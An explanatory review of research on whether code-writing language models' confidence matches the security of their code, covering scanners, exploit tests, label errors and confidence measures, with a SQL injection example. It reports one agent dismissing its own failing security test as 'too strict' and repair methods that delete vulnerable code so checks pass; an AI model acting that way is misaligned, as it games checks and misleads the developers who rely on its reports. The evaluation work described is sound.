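# Do code language models know when their code is insecure? Measuring confidence against security outcomes

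## What it means for a model to know that its code is insecure

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write a growing share of the world's software, and attackers can exploit some of it. After a model writes a program, researchers can ask it for the probability that the program is secure, or derive one from its outputs. Security calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the code is actually secure. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) describe their paper, *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, as the first large-scale study of it.

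Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that looks up a customer by name, and the model returns this Python code:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The text in capitals is SQL, the language programs use to query databases. For the name Alice, the function asks for rows `WHERE name = 'Alice'` and returns Alice's record. It passes a test that expects Alice's record and one that expects no result for a name not in the table. But if a visitor to the website types `' OR '1'='1` into the name box, the opening quotation mark closes the string early, and the database receives `WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. The second condition is true of every row, so the visitor gets the whole customer table.

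A small change fixes this. `db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))` sends the query and the name to the database separately, so the database never treats the name as part of the command. Programmers call this a prepared statement. The *GenAI Code Security Report*, which the code-scanning company Veracode began publishing in July 2025, uses the same two designs to show how a developer can leave a security decision to the model by asking for a query without specifying how to build it.

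A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do harm. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered catalogue of the underlying types of weakness, and it lists the flaw above, SQL injection, as CWE-89. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) gives SQL injection a severity of 8.8 out of 10, using a GitHub method that takes the 75th percentile of the scores of recorded vulnerabilities of that type.

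The lookup function is functionally correct because it does what the developer asked, and ordinary tests confirm this. Its security depends on what it does with inputs that an adversary picks. Siddiq and colleagues point out that a functional failure shows up as a failed test or a crash, while a vulnerability may stay hidden until somebody exploits it.

Code can also be secure without working. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rebuild parts of software projects with known vulnerabilities. They note that an agent that implements nothing would pass all their security tests, so their main result is the share of programs that both work and resist attack. Siddiq and colleagues likewise set their security label to 1 only if a program passes all its functional tests and no attack on it succeeds.

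### Calibration and discrimination

Write x for a prompt, y for the program that the model produces, S for the security label (1 for secure, 0 for insecure) and c for the model's confidence that y is secure. Over a stated set of prompts, the model is calibrated if

P(S = 1 | c = p) = p, for every value p that the confidence takes.

A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the programs it rates 0.8 are secure. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) applied this definition to code-generating models, with functional correctness as the outcome.

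Calibration is defined by frequencies, so no single program can show whether a model is calibrated. It also depends on the set of prompts. If the tasks get harder and the model's confidence stays the same, a calibrated model becomes overconfident.

Calibrated confidence scores can still be useless for telling secure programs from insecure ones. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced code that was both functional and secure on 113 of 450 tasks, or 25.1%. If it had given every program a confidence of 0.251, it would have been perfectly calibrated on those tasks, but nobody could have used the scores to find the 113. Such scores lack discrimination, the ability to rank secure programs above insecure ones. A model can also discriminate without being calibrated. If it gave 0.99 to every secure program and 0.95 to every insecure one, it would rank them perfectly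 while greatly overrating the insecure ones.

A developer would want both, because the practical use of confidence is to decide which code to review. Spiess and colleagues sketch a policy in which a team skims high-confidence code, reviews medium-confidence code carefully, and rejects low-confidence code or rewrites the prompt. Such a policy would be more useful for security than for functional correctness, since passing tests do not reveal the flaw in the customer lookup. Whether developers would respond sensibly to the confidence score is a separate question.

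### Why generated code is a hard case

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. If it sorts e-mail into spam and other mail, it spreads its probability over two labels, and the probability on "spam" is already an estimate of the chance that "spam" is right. A code generator has no such list. Many millions of different texts would do the customer lookup safely, with other variable names, other comments or another database library. The chance that the model writes a secure program for prompt x is a sum over all of them,

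P(secure | x) = Σ P(y | x) · S(x, y), taken over every program y,

whereas the probability the model computes as it writes, P(y | x), belongs to one exact text. A model could place 99% of its probability on safe lookups and still give each of them less than one chance in a million.

A model can assign high probability to insecure code because programmers have often written it. Veracode hypothesizes that models write flawed code because public code contains both safe and unsafe designs, seldom labeled, so models learn both as legitimate answers. Spiess and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary bugs. In one example, GPT-3.5 completed a line of Python with a known bug, at an average probability of 91% per token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Across thousands of completed lines, only 52% of those with an average above 90% passed their tests.

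A program also has to be judged by something outside the model. A classifier's output can be compared with the correct label in the data set. For code, Spiess and colleagues observe that requiring an exact match with a reference solution is too strict, because different code may work just as well. Someone must instead run tests, use a scanner (a tool that searches source code for insecure patterns without running it) or read the program, and all three methods are fallible.

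*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues that an automated attacker's failure to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists, because "not found" often means "not reached". It adds that code written today may not withstand attacks by next year's models, so its label could change from secure to insecure even if the program stays the same. In practice, S = 1 means that a particular judge found no vulnerability, and a model calibrated against a lenient judge will look overconfident when measured against a stricter one.

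Researchers can also measure confidence in different units of code, whether a token, a line, a whole program or a patch (a set of changes to existing code). In an illustration by Spiess and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex was well calibrated on single tokens, while GPT-3.5 was poorly calibrated on whole lines. The models and the methods of obtaining confidence also differed, so the unit alone may not explain the contrast.

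A single call can make a long program insecure. Wu and colleagues describe a 207-line Java class by the model Kimi-K3 that passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because of how it parsed uploaded files. The call `new Yaml().load(text)` let the contents of an uploaded file determine which kinds of Java object the program would create. Even a sharp drop in confidence at that call would barely lower the average over the whole class. In other cases, no single line looks wrong. For example, whether an attacker can forge entries in a program's log depends on where the logged text came from, which may be another file.

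### Four senses of knowing

Whether a model "knows" that its customer lookup is insecure could mean four things, and each calls for its own experiment.

In one experiment, researchers ask the model for the probability that a program is secure, repeat this for many programs, and compare the answers with the labels. Siddiq and colleagues use "knowing" only for success at this task, not for when a model recognises known weakness patterns or explains its own code without giving a probability.

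Another test uses only the order of the model's confidence scores. The model passes if it gives the lookup with the concatenated query a lower score than the version with the prepared statement, even if all its scores are far too high.

A researcher can also ask the model to review the program it wrote. The model succeeds if it points to the second line and identifies the injection. It could review anyone's code in the same way, and the task doesn't involve probabilities.

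The last experiment uses the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while reading or writing code, instead of its answers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the code is secure. If the probe succeeds on programs that were not in its training data, the activations contain usable information about security, regardless of how the model answers questions about it.

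Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. Always answering 0.251 passes the first test on the set of tasks that figure comes from, but fails the second. A model might rate a program 0.9 secure and then identify the injection when reviewing the same program. A probe might find a signal that has no effect on the model's output.

Wu and colleagues did not measure confidence, but two of their observations bear on the distinction. They reran four models with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks on which the code was functional and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and by about 16 points each for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. Three of the four could evidently write safer code than they had written unprompted, so an insecure program is poor proof of ignorance.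 (Nor does the gain show that the models could have said which of their first programs were flawed, since nobody asked them.)

The other observation comes from security experts' audit of 20 failed runs per model. Kimi-K3 sometimes wrote tests that exposed a security anomaly in its own code, but wrongly concluded that "the test is too strict" and left the flaw in place.

Secure code does not prove knowledge either. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) examined programs that must check the cryptographic signature on a login token. Among working programs, 73% of those written in Go were vulnerable, compared with only 4% of those written in Python. The Python library will not decode a token unless the programmer names the permitted algorithm, so nearly every Python program named one. This design accounts for much of the Python programs' safety, and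 a model could benefit from it without representing the danger at all.

### How often generated code is insecure

How confident a model should be depends on how often its code is secure, and recent estimates vary widely, with scanners giving the more favourable ones. Veracode (2026) reported in October that 18 current models produced the secure implementation in 62% of its tasks on average, up from 56% in its previous edition. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest, at 73% each. Veracode sells scanning, and its first report checked whether programs compiled but not whether they worked.

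The pass rate varies widely by type of flaw. Veracode reports 84% for SQL injection and 13% for log injection, where an attacker forges log entries. Its four category rates average about 50%, so they presumably cover a different pool of models from the 62% figure. Veracode's explanation for the gap is that a prepared statement prevents SQL injection wherever the input comes from, while protecting a log requires knowing which data an outsider controls.

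*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security firm IOActive, ran 730 prompts through 27 models and coding tools and checked the resulting code with 72 automated detectors. Its summary lists 31.6% of the samples as fully vulnerable, but a later page gives 34.3%.

Studies that run and attack each program can measure how many of the working programs are insecure. Santos de Moura and colleagues analysed 380,800 programs that 32 models wrote for CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks in five languages. Among the newest flagship models they tested, the share of each model's programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of Gemini's programs worked, about 30% of its working programs were insecure.

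The figures are much worse for agents that work inside real projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of functionally correct programs. On the newer benchmark from Wu and colleagues, six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks but produced code that was both functional and secure on only 16.4% to 25.1%. The tasks all come from real vulnerabilities, and the selection favoured difficult cases, so the result is weak evidence about typical machine-written code. The older and smaller models that Siddiq and colleagues tested did worse still. On 100 Python tasks, each designed to provoke a particular weakness, 5.4% to 17.3% of their programs were secure by a similar measure that combined function and security.

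GPT-5.6 Sol appears in three of these data sets. Veracode's scanner passed 70% of the model's programs. On CWEval, 13% of its programs worked but were open to attack. On the tasks of Wu and colleagues, 24.7% were both functional and secure. A model that always stated a confidence of 0.7 would be calibrated on Veracode's set and overconfident by about 45 percentage points on Wu and colleagues' tasks. Part of that difference comes from the judge and the definition of "secure" rather than from the code.

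## Deciding which programs count as secure

Researchers label programs as secure or insecure using scanners, exploit tests that attack the running program, or reviews by people or other models. Studies compare the model's confidence with these labels, so labeling mistakes appear in the results as mistakes by the model.

### Scanners

A scanner checks source code against a list of rules, each describing an insecure pattern. Bandit, a scanner for Python, is one of the simplest. According to PyCQA, the developer group that maintains it, Bandit turns each file into a syntax tree (a map of the code's grammatical structure) and runs plugins on its nodes. One plugin looks for text that resembles SQL and is joined to a variable. The customer lookup builds its query this way, so Bandit would flag it, even if the variable held a constant that no visitor could change.

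More elaborate rules follow data through the program, which the company behind the Semgrep scanner calls taint tracking. A rule lists sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, the calls where that data could do harm. The scanner follows the data through assignments and function calls, and reports a finding if the data reaches a sink without first being checked or cleaned. If the customer's name comes from a web form, the concatenation puts untrusted data into `query`, which then reaches the sink, `db.execute(query)`. With a prepared statement, the name is passed as a separate argument, which a well-written rule doesn't treat as dangerous.

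A scanner's results also depend on how far it follows the data. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, loads a program into a database and runs its rules as queries. It can analyze local data flow, within one function, or global data flow, across the whole program, which takes longer to compute. If one file reads the web form and another builds a query from the input, a local analysis cannot connect them.

Scanners often analyze generated code as fragments, without the surrounding program. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 1,916 samples listed as vulnerable in CyberSecEval, an earlier benchmark. CyberSecEval's own scanner flagged only 562 of them, because syntax errors and missing dependencies hampered its analysis.

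Rules also fail on complete programs. Peng and colleagues demonstrate this with a CodeQL rule that looks for code that checks a web address by searching its text for a permitted domain, using Python's `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`. Such a check is weak because an attacker can put the permitted name elsewhere in the address, as in `https://evil.com/?x=example.com`. The rule caught two insecure programs, but it missed two others that differed only slightly and flagged a secure one. It describes one way of writing the check, but programmers can write the same check in many ways.

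Different scanners can give very different results on the same code. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, ran the scanners CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer on programs by a version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained to write safer code. CodeQL passed 98.8% of them, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. They also inspected a sample of another model's programs by hand and found that all three scanners had missed more than half of the insecure ones. In a separate example, CodeQL passed a program that runs a user's shell script without checking it for malicious commands.

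Running several scanners helps, but *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) points to evaluations in which combined tools still missed substantial numbers of vulnerabilities. False alarms may be easier to reduce. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi (2026) reviewed 500 false alarms in Java projects, found recurring causes, and refined the queries to eliminate 81.8% of the alarms. The refinements were based on those same alarms, so the gain on new code may be smaller.

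A scanner's error rates also depend on the choice of tasks, so an error rate from one benchmark is a poor guide to another. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared Bandit and Semgrep with independent judges on working programs. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with security tests, the two scanners together flagged only 4% to 6% of the insecure programs. On RiskyPy, which includes only tasks where a scanner had flagged a model's solution, they flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs. They also flagged 70% to 86% of the secure programs there, a range calculated from the published figures.

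### Exploit tests

An exploit test runs the program and checks whether an attack succeeds. For the customer lookup, it could pass in `' OR '1'='1` and check whether the function returns any customers, regardless of how the program built the query.

CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has tasks covering 31 types of weakness and tests for the harm each would cause. The tests use a time limit to detect inputs that could freeze a program. For memory errors in C, they run the program with an address sanitizer, a compiler feature that reports access outside the permitted memory. For SQL injection, they check whether the data has been altered.

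Each task also comes with reference programs used to check the tests. A secure reference program must pass every test, while an insecure one must pass the functional tests but fail at least one security test. Together, these results show that the vulnerability is real and that a programmer can avoid it without breaking the function.

A failed exploit is much weaker evidence that a program is secure than a successful exploit is that it's insecure, because a program could block a SQL injection that uses a quotation mark and still reveal customer records through an error message.

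An attack can also fail because the program is broken. BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, requires each server to listen on an address that the tests can reach. Semgrep flags this setting as a risk. When Lunghi and colleagues passed Semgrep's warnings to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash while it wrote code, the model often changed the address, so neither users nor attackers could connect. The share of applications that the exploits broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

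### Human and model reviewers

Unlike a rule, a reviewer can take a program's purpose into account, but reviewers can disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Lunghi and colleagues had two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, label the same 50 RiskyPy programs, and the two agreed on 33. One considered 30 programs secure and the other 17, so a model that always gave a confidence of 0.6 would be calibrated according to the first engineer's labels and overconfident by 26 percentage points according to the second's.

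Reviewers seem to agree more when they are asked a narrower question. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers looked for one named weakness in each of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Two people reviewed 108 of these programs, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.94, compared with 0.36 for the two engineers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. However, a program labelled secure in this way may still contain other weaknesses.

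Language models are much cheaper reviewers, but their quality varies. Dai and colleagues tried Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3.3-70B, which flagged nearly every insecure program but also nearly every secure one. In one case, Qwen flagged a program for leaking sensitive data into its log, although the program had no log. Lunghi and colleagues got better results with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which gave the same label as their engineers 85% of the time on the 33 programs where the engineers agreed. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) adds that model reviewers' verdicts vary widely with the prompt and context, and that they don't observe the program running.

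### How label errors distort calibration

Take a group of programs to which a model gave about the same confidence, and let a be the share that is truly secure. Suppose the scanner flags a share r of the insecure programs and, wrongly, a share f of the secure ones. It passes the secure programs that it doesn't flag, a(1 − f), and the insecure ones that it misses, (1 − a)(1 − r). The measured secure rate is therefore

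a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − r).

Suppose the model gave every program in the group a confidence of 0.8, but only 40% are secure. If the scanner flags half of the insecure programs and a tenth of the secure ones, the measured share of secure programs is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. The model then appears overconfident by 14 percentage points, when it is actually overconfident by 40.

Scanner errors don't always flatter the model. Rearranging the formula gives

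measured secure rate = (1 − r) + a(r − f).

As the true rate rises from 0% to 100%, this scanner's measured rate rises only from 50% to 90%. A perfectly calibrated model would look badly underconfident on programs it rated 0.1, because 54% of them would pass. It would look overconfident by 10 points on programs it rated 1.0. The scanner's two kinds of error cancel out only when the true rate is about 83%.

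Scanner errors also make confidence scores look worse at separating secure programs from insecure ones. Suppose a scanner flags r = 50% of insecure programs and f = 10% of secure ones. If 20% of one group of programs and 80% of another are secure, the scanner passes 58% and 82%, which shrinks the difference from 60 points to 24. In general, the scanner multiplies the difference by r − f, so one that flags secure and insecure programs equally often would make every confidence score look useless.

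The 2025 version of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* gives enough detail to calculate r and f for five judges. The sample had 44 programs, but the published counts add up to 42, half of them secure.

| Judge | Insecure programs flagged (r) | Secure programs flagged (f) | Share passed (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 (10%) | 0 of 21 (0%) | 95% |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 (14%) | 2 of 21 (10%) | 88% |
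| Bearer | 9 of 21 (43%) | 6 of 21 (29%) | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 (95%) | 18 of 21 (86%) | 10% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 of 21 (100%) | 21 of 21 (100%) | 0% |

The sample is small and comes from one model, so these rates are rough. Still, a model that gave all 42 programs a confidence of 0.95 would look almost perfectly calibrated against CodeQL's labels and about as overconfident as possible against Llama's. The real gap between its confidence and the share of secure programs would be 45 points.

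A scanner can get the overall share of secure programs right while mislabeling many individual programs. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, human reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure, and Semgrep passed 60%. But Semgrep missed 46% of the insecure programs and, by calculation, flagged about 31% of the secure ones, and these errors happened to balance. A study with these error rates would get the model's average overconfidence about right, but every group's measured secure rate would lie between 46% and 69%, whatever its true rate.

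If researchers know r and f, they can solve the formula for a:

a = (measured secure rate − 1 + r) / (r − f).

For the scanner in the worked case, the correction turns the measured 66% back into 40%. Researchers can estimate r and f by checking a sample by hand, preferably from the same benchmark. The correction becomes unreliable when r and f are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies every error in the estimates. With CodeQL's rates in the table, an error of one point in the measured secure rate would shift a by more than ten points.

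Exploit tests are simpler to interpret. They rarely mark a secure program as insecure, so f is close to zero and nearly all the error comes from missed attacks. The measured secure rate is therefore an upper limit on the true rate, and the overconfidence a study finds is a lower limit on the true overconfidence.

### When the model and the judge miss the same flaws

The derivation assumes that the scanner's errors are independent of the model's confidence. Its chance of flagging an insecure program must be the same at every level of confidence, and so must its chance of raising a false alarm on a secure program. This assumption could easily be false, because an obvious flaw may both lower the model's confidence and match a scanner rule, while a subtle flaw may do neither.

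In the worked case, suppose the scanner catches only 20% of the insecure programs in the group rated 0.8, because the model gives high ratings to programs whose flaws no scanner rule describes. The measured secure rate becomes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84. The model appears slightly underconfident, although it is still overconfident by 40 points.

Shared blind spots can also make confidence scores appear to discriminate when they don't. Suppose a second group, with low confidence, is also 40% secure, but the scanner catches 80% of its insecure programs because their flaws are obvious. The scanner passes 48% of this group and 84% of the first. The confidence scores seem to separate secure programs from insecure ones, but they only separate programs by how easily the scanner can find their flaws.

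Firouzi and Ghafari describe a flaw that both GPT-4o and the security scanners missed. GPT-4o had criticised and improved its own code for redirecting visitors to another page. The revised code was supposed to allow only addresses at example.com, but it could accept `https://example.com@evil.com`, which takes the visitor to evil.com. GPT-4o frequently proposed this code as secure, and neither Semgrep nor CodeQL flagged it. The model found the flaw once the researchers mentioned the type of risk. One example does not show how common such shared errors are, but a study could measure this by hand-checking samples at both high and low confidence.

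The problem is likely to be worse if the model has received the scanner's feedback. Lunghi and colleagues tested four methods of passing scanner warnings to a model, each on three models. On RiskyPy, all 12 combinations significantly increased the share of programs that worked and had no warnings, but only two significantly increased the share that worked and were secure according to the independent reviewer. The flaws that remain after such feedback are disproportionately ones the scanner misses, so its earlier error rates no longer apply. Having a model review its own code raises a similar concern, because whatever made it confident may also affect its review.

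### Three security labels

Even with a perfect judge, researchers have to decide how to treat programs that don't work, such as a customer lookup that always returns an empty list. They can label the lookup secure because it has no vulnerability. They can use the joint label, under which it fails because it doesn't do what the developer asked. Or they can exclude it and calculate the conditional secure rate, which is the share of secure programs among those that pass their functional tests.

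Let w be the share of programs that work, s the share of working programs that are secure, and b the share of broken programs in which the judge finds nothing. Then

- no vulnerability found = ws + (1 − w)b
- joint label = ws
- conditional secure rate = s

If 60% of programs work, half of those are secure, and the judge finds nothing in the broken ones, then the judge finds nothing in 70% of all programs, 30% of all programs both work and are secure, and 50% of working programs are secure. Broken programs account for 40 of the 70 points in the first rate. They lower the second rate because it doesn't count a program as secure unless it works, even if the program is harmless.

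Attempts to make code safer can raise one rate and lower another. In one of the repair methods Lunghi and colleagues tested, the model rewrites its code until Semgrep reports no issues. They applied it to Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on the 73 RiskyPy tasks, and GPT-5.1 judged both function and security.

| | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Program works | 72.6% | 46.6% |
| No vulnerability found by Semgrep | 26.0% | 98.6% |
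| No vulnerability found by GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 69.9% |
| Joint label | 31.5% | 27.4% |
| Conditional secure rate | 43.4% | 58.8% |

The repair nearly solved the problem as measured by Semgrep, but it slightly reduced the number of programs that counted as good under the joint label. The conditional secure rate still rose, partly because many programs had stopped working and were excluded from the calculation.

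Empty functions like this do occur in practice. Dai and colleagues asked a model for code that creates files and writes a random digit in each. A method for making generated code safer then removed everything except the imports and the function declaration. The result would pass every security check. They also inspected 63 programs that another such method, PromSec, had changed from working and insecure to broken and "secure". In 92% of them, PromSec had simply removed the vulnerable code.

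Other programs fail because they are too strict. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a CWEval task that stores values in the header of a web response. An attacker who can insert a line break into a value could add their own header lines. Given descriptions of possibly relevant weaknesses, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote a program that blocked line breaks but also rejected ordinary lists of languages such as `en-US, en;q=0.9`. The program was secure but failed the functional tests, so its joint label is zero, the same as for a program that exposes the customer table.

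Dai and colleagues use a graded version of the joint label, called SAFE. A secure program scores (eᵖ − 1)/(e − 1), where p is the share of functional tests it passes, so passing half of them gives 0.38. SAFE is useful for comparing code-generation methods, but it fits less well with a confidence score, because a probability of being secure refers to a yes-or-no outcome.

### The False Security Confidence rate

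Ren (2026), in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, proposes a measure for programs that work but are insecure:

False Security Confidence rate = (working and insecure programs) / (working programs).

The share of working programs that are insecure is 1 minus the conditional secure rate. Ren divides by working programs because dividing by all programs would mix a model's general coding ability with its security. Suppose two models each produce working but insecure programs 10% of the time, but 20% of the first model's programs work and 80% of the second's do. Their rates are then 50% and 12.5%, so a developer who accepts any program that passes the tests is four times as likely to get an insecure one from the first model.

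The "confidence" in the rate's name is the trust that people place in a program because it works, so the rate does not measure the model's own confidence. Two models whose programs were equally secure would have the same rate even if one gave all its insecure programs a confidence of 0.99 and the other gave all of its own 0.01. Ren's note sets out definitions and a plan for later studies but reports no data.

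Al Mamun and Uddin give figures that illustrate the rate, though they don't use Ren's term. As a baseline for SecGent, their system for generating secure code, they gave four open-weight models the CWEval tasks without mentioning security. Of the programs that worked, 29.2% failed the security tests, and the rate for each model was between about 28% and 31%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced working code 84.7% of the time and working code that was also secure 81.2% of the time, so only about 4% of its working programs were insecure.

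Some insecure programs work and raise no scanner warning, even though running or analysing them confirms that an attacker could exploit them. Ren calls these programs FSC-hard. Developers are least likely to catch them, because neither the functional tests nor the scanner shows a problem. They may be common on some tasks. In the SecEvalPlus experiments of Lunghi and colleagues, more than 94% of the working programs that failed a security test had no warning from either scanner.

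Ren recommends always reporting the rate with at least the share of programs that work. Readers shown only the rate would see the RiskyPy repairs as progress, because it fell from 56.6% to 41.2%, but the share of programs that worked also fell, from 72.6% to 46.6%.

### Matching the label to the question

The right label depends on what the researchers asked the model. If they ask for the probability that a program does its job and resists attack, they should use the joint label. If they ask how likely a program is to be secure given that it passes its tests, they should score only the programs that pass. For a question about SQL injection, they need a label for SQL injection alone, like those of Firouzi and Ghafari. And if they ask whether CodeQL will report a problem, CodeQL's output is correct by definition, so they don't need the corrections for scanner error.

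A mismatch between the question and the label can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gave each of the repaired RiskyPy programs a 0.7 chance of containing no vulnerability. GPT-5.1 found none in 69.9% of them, so the model would be almost perfectly calibrated by that label. Under the joint label, it would look overconfident by 43 points, mostly because its estimates covered only security, while the joint label also requires the code to work. The question "is this program secure?" doesn't establish how researchers will count a program that does nothing, so the prompt should specify this.

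## Getting a confidence score from the model

To test calibration, researchers need a number from the model to compare with each security label. They can take it from the probabilities the model computes while writing the program, from its answer to a question about the finished program, or from how closely its programs agree across many attempts at the same task. These signals can differ widely for the same program. Nearly all the research compares them with functional correctness, so we mostly don't know how well they work for security.

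### Average token probability

A language model writes code one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, turn the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote into a score, the length-normalised log-probability:

c = exp( (1/n) · Σ log P(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, x) ), summed over i = 1 to n

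Here x is the prompt, z₁ to zₙ are the tokens, and log is the natural logarithm. The formula averages the log-probabilities and converts the average back into a number between 0 and 1. Take the line `return db.execute(query)`, with invented probabilities:

| Token | `return` | `db` | `.execute` | `(` | `query` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
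| Logarithm | −0.051 | −0.105 | −0.223 | −0.010 | −0.105 | −0.357 |

The logarithms add up to about −0.85. Dividing by six gives −0.142, and exp(−0.142) is 0.87. Without the division, the score would be the product of the six probabilities, 0.43, and would shrink as the code got longer. A 200-token function with the same average would score less than one in a trillion. Spiess and colleagues mostly used the ordinary mean of the probabilities, which is also 0.87 here, but found that the version in the formula did slightly and consistently better.

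The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the token probabilities anyway. Researchers can't always access them, though. Siddiq and colleagues could get them for their OpenAI and Google models, but not from the service they used to run Qwen3-Coder-Next.

The score measures how predictable the text is, and insecure code can be predictable because programmers have often written it. A safe lookup that uses a less familiar library could therefore score lower than an insecure one.

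Even when the model assigns a fair chance to the safe design, averaging hides it. Suppose the lookup has 40 tokens, and the model gave 39 of them a probability of 0.98. The remaining token is the quotation mark that begins the insecure concatenation. The model gave it 0.5 and gave the other 0.5 to the question mark of a prepared statement. The whole function still scores 0.96. It would have scored 0.98 if the model had given the quotation mark 0.98 too, so an even split on the token that decides between the secure and insecure designs lowers the score by less than 0.02.

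Some vulnerabilities consist of missing code, so they have no tokens to score. For example, a function might delete a customer's account without checking who sent the request. Any uncertainty about leaving out the check would show up only at the point where the model could have started it but started another statement instead.

### Token entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability at one position, whichever token it ended up writing:

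H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

In the lookup, an even split between the quotation mark and the question mark gives an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. A split of 0.98 to 0.02 gives only 0.10. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) averages only the five highest entropies in a program. The reasoning is that a single wrong token can break a program, so the uncertainty worth measuring is in a few places.

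This partly fixes the dilution problem, since the uncertain token in the lookup now has a good chance of being counted. But entropy is just as high when a model's probability is split between two variable names, and five harmless choices like that would push the important token out of the average. The score can also miss an insecure habit, which we would expect to produce low entropy. If the model almost always concatenates, the decisive token has an entropy of about 0.10 and doesn't stand out.

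The method needs only one pass. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, it took 2.3 seconds per problem with the model Qwen3-14B, compared with 7.1 seconds for a method that compares several programs. However, it needs the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't write, which many commercial services don't provide.

When *Code Is More Than Text* computed the confidence score from comments alone, the score ranked incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not. But dropping the comments made the full score slightly worse, so the paper recommends keeping them in.

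### Asking for a number

Verbalised confidence is the probability that a model states when asked. Siddiq and colleagues first have the model write the program. In a separate call, they ask it for the probability that the code is secure, and it replies in JSON, a structured text format, with one field for the number and one for its reasoning. They obtain functional confidence the same way, using a different question.

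The separate call matters because mentioning a security rating in the request for code might change the code the model writes. Wu and colleagues found that adding a single sentence about vulnerabilities can change the code a great deal.

Asking for a confidence score works with any model and takes one short call per question, in which the model reads the program again. Of the signals that take little compute, only this one could reflect the program as a whole. For example, a model may detect a concatenated query when rereading the program, even though every token of the query was predictable when written. When the stated confidence is wrong, it is usually too high. Siddiq and colleagues warn that the number may reflect habits of language more than actual uncertainty.

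In a variant that doesn't ask for a number, Spiess and colleagues asked the model whether the code was correct, true or false, and used the probability it gave to the token "True" as its confidence. A model can also give probability to other spellings or unrelated tokens, so they tried a normalised version that divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" gets 0.30 and "False" gets 0.10, the raw confidence is 0.30 and the normalised confidence is 0.75. Both versions again require access to token probabilities, but only for one token of the answer.

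### Reasoning before rating

Siddiq and colleagues also had the models list potential vulnerability patterns before giving a number. They call this self-consistency prompting, which is confusing because self-consistency usually means sampling several lines of reasoning and checking whether they agree.

Their ordinary format puts the number field before the reasoning field. A model writes from left to right, so if it follows that order, its reasoning can explain the number but not influence it. If the model lists the vulnerabilities first, the list can influence the number. For the customer lookup, the model might write "SQL injection through `name`" and then choose the number with that phrase already in its context.

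Having the model list possible flaws before it rates its confidence makes the answer longer for every program, and it can also move the rating in the wrong direction. Injection is a plausible concern for almost any function that uses a database, so the list could lower the rating of safe and unsafe lookups alike. That would reduce overconfidence without helping anyone find the unsafe ones. If the list omits the actual flaw, it gives the model a reason to rate the code highly.

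### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model solves the same task many times, it is presumably more certain when the solutions agree than when they all differ, but it is hard to decide what counts as agreement. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two functions, one that finds the largest number in a list and one that finds the smallest. They differ in little more than a `<` or `>`, so methods that compare text treat them as nearly identical, even though they do opposite things.

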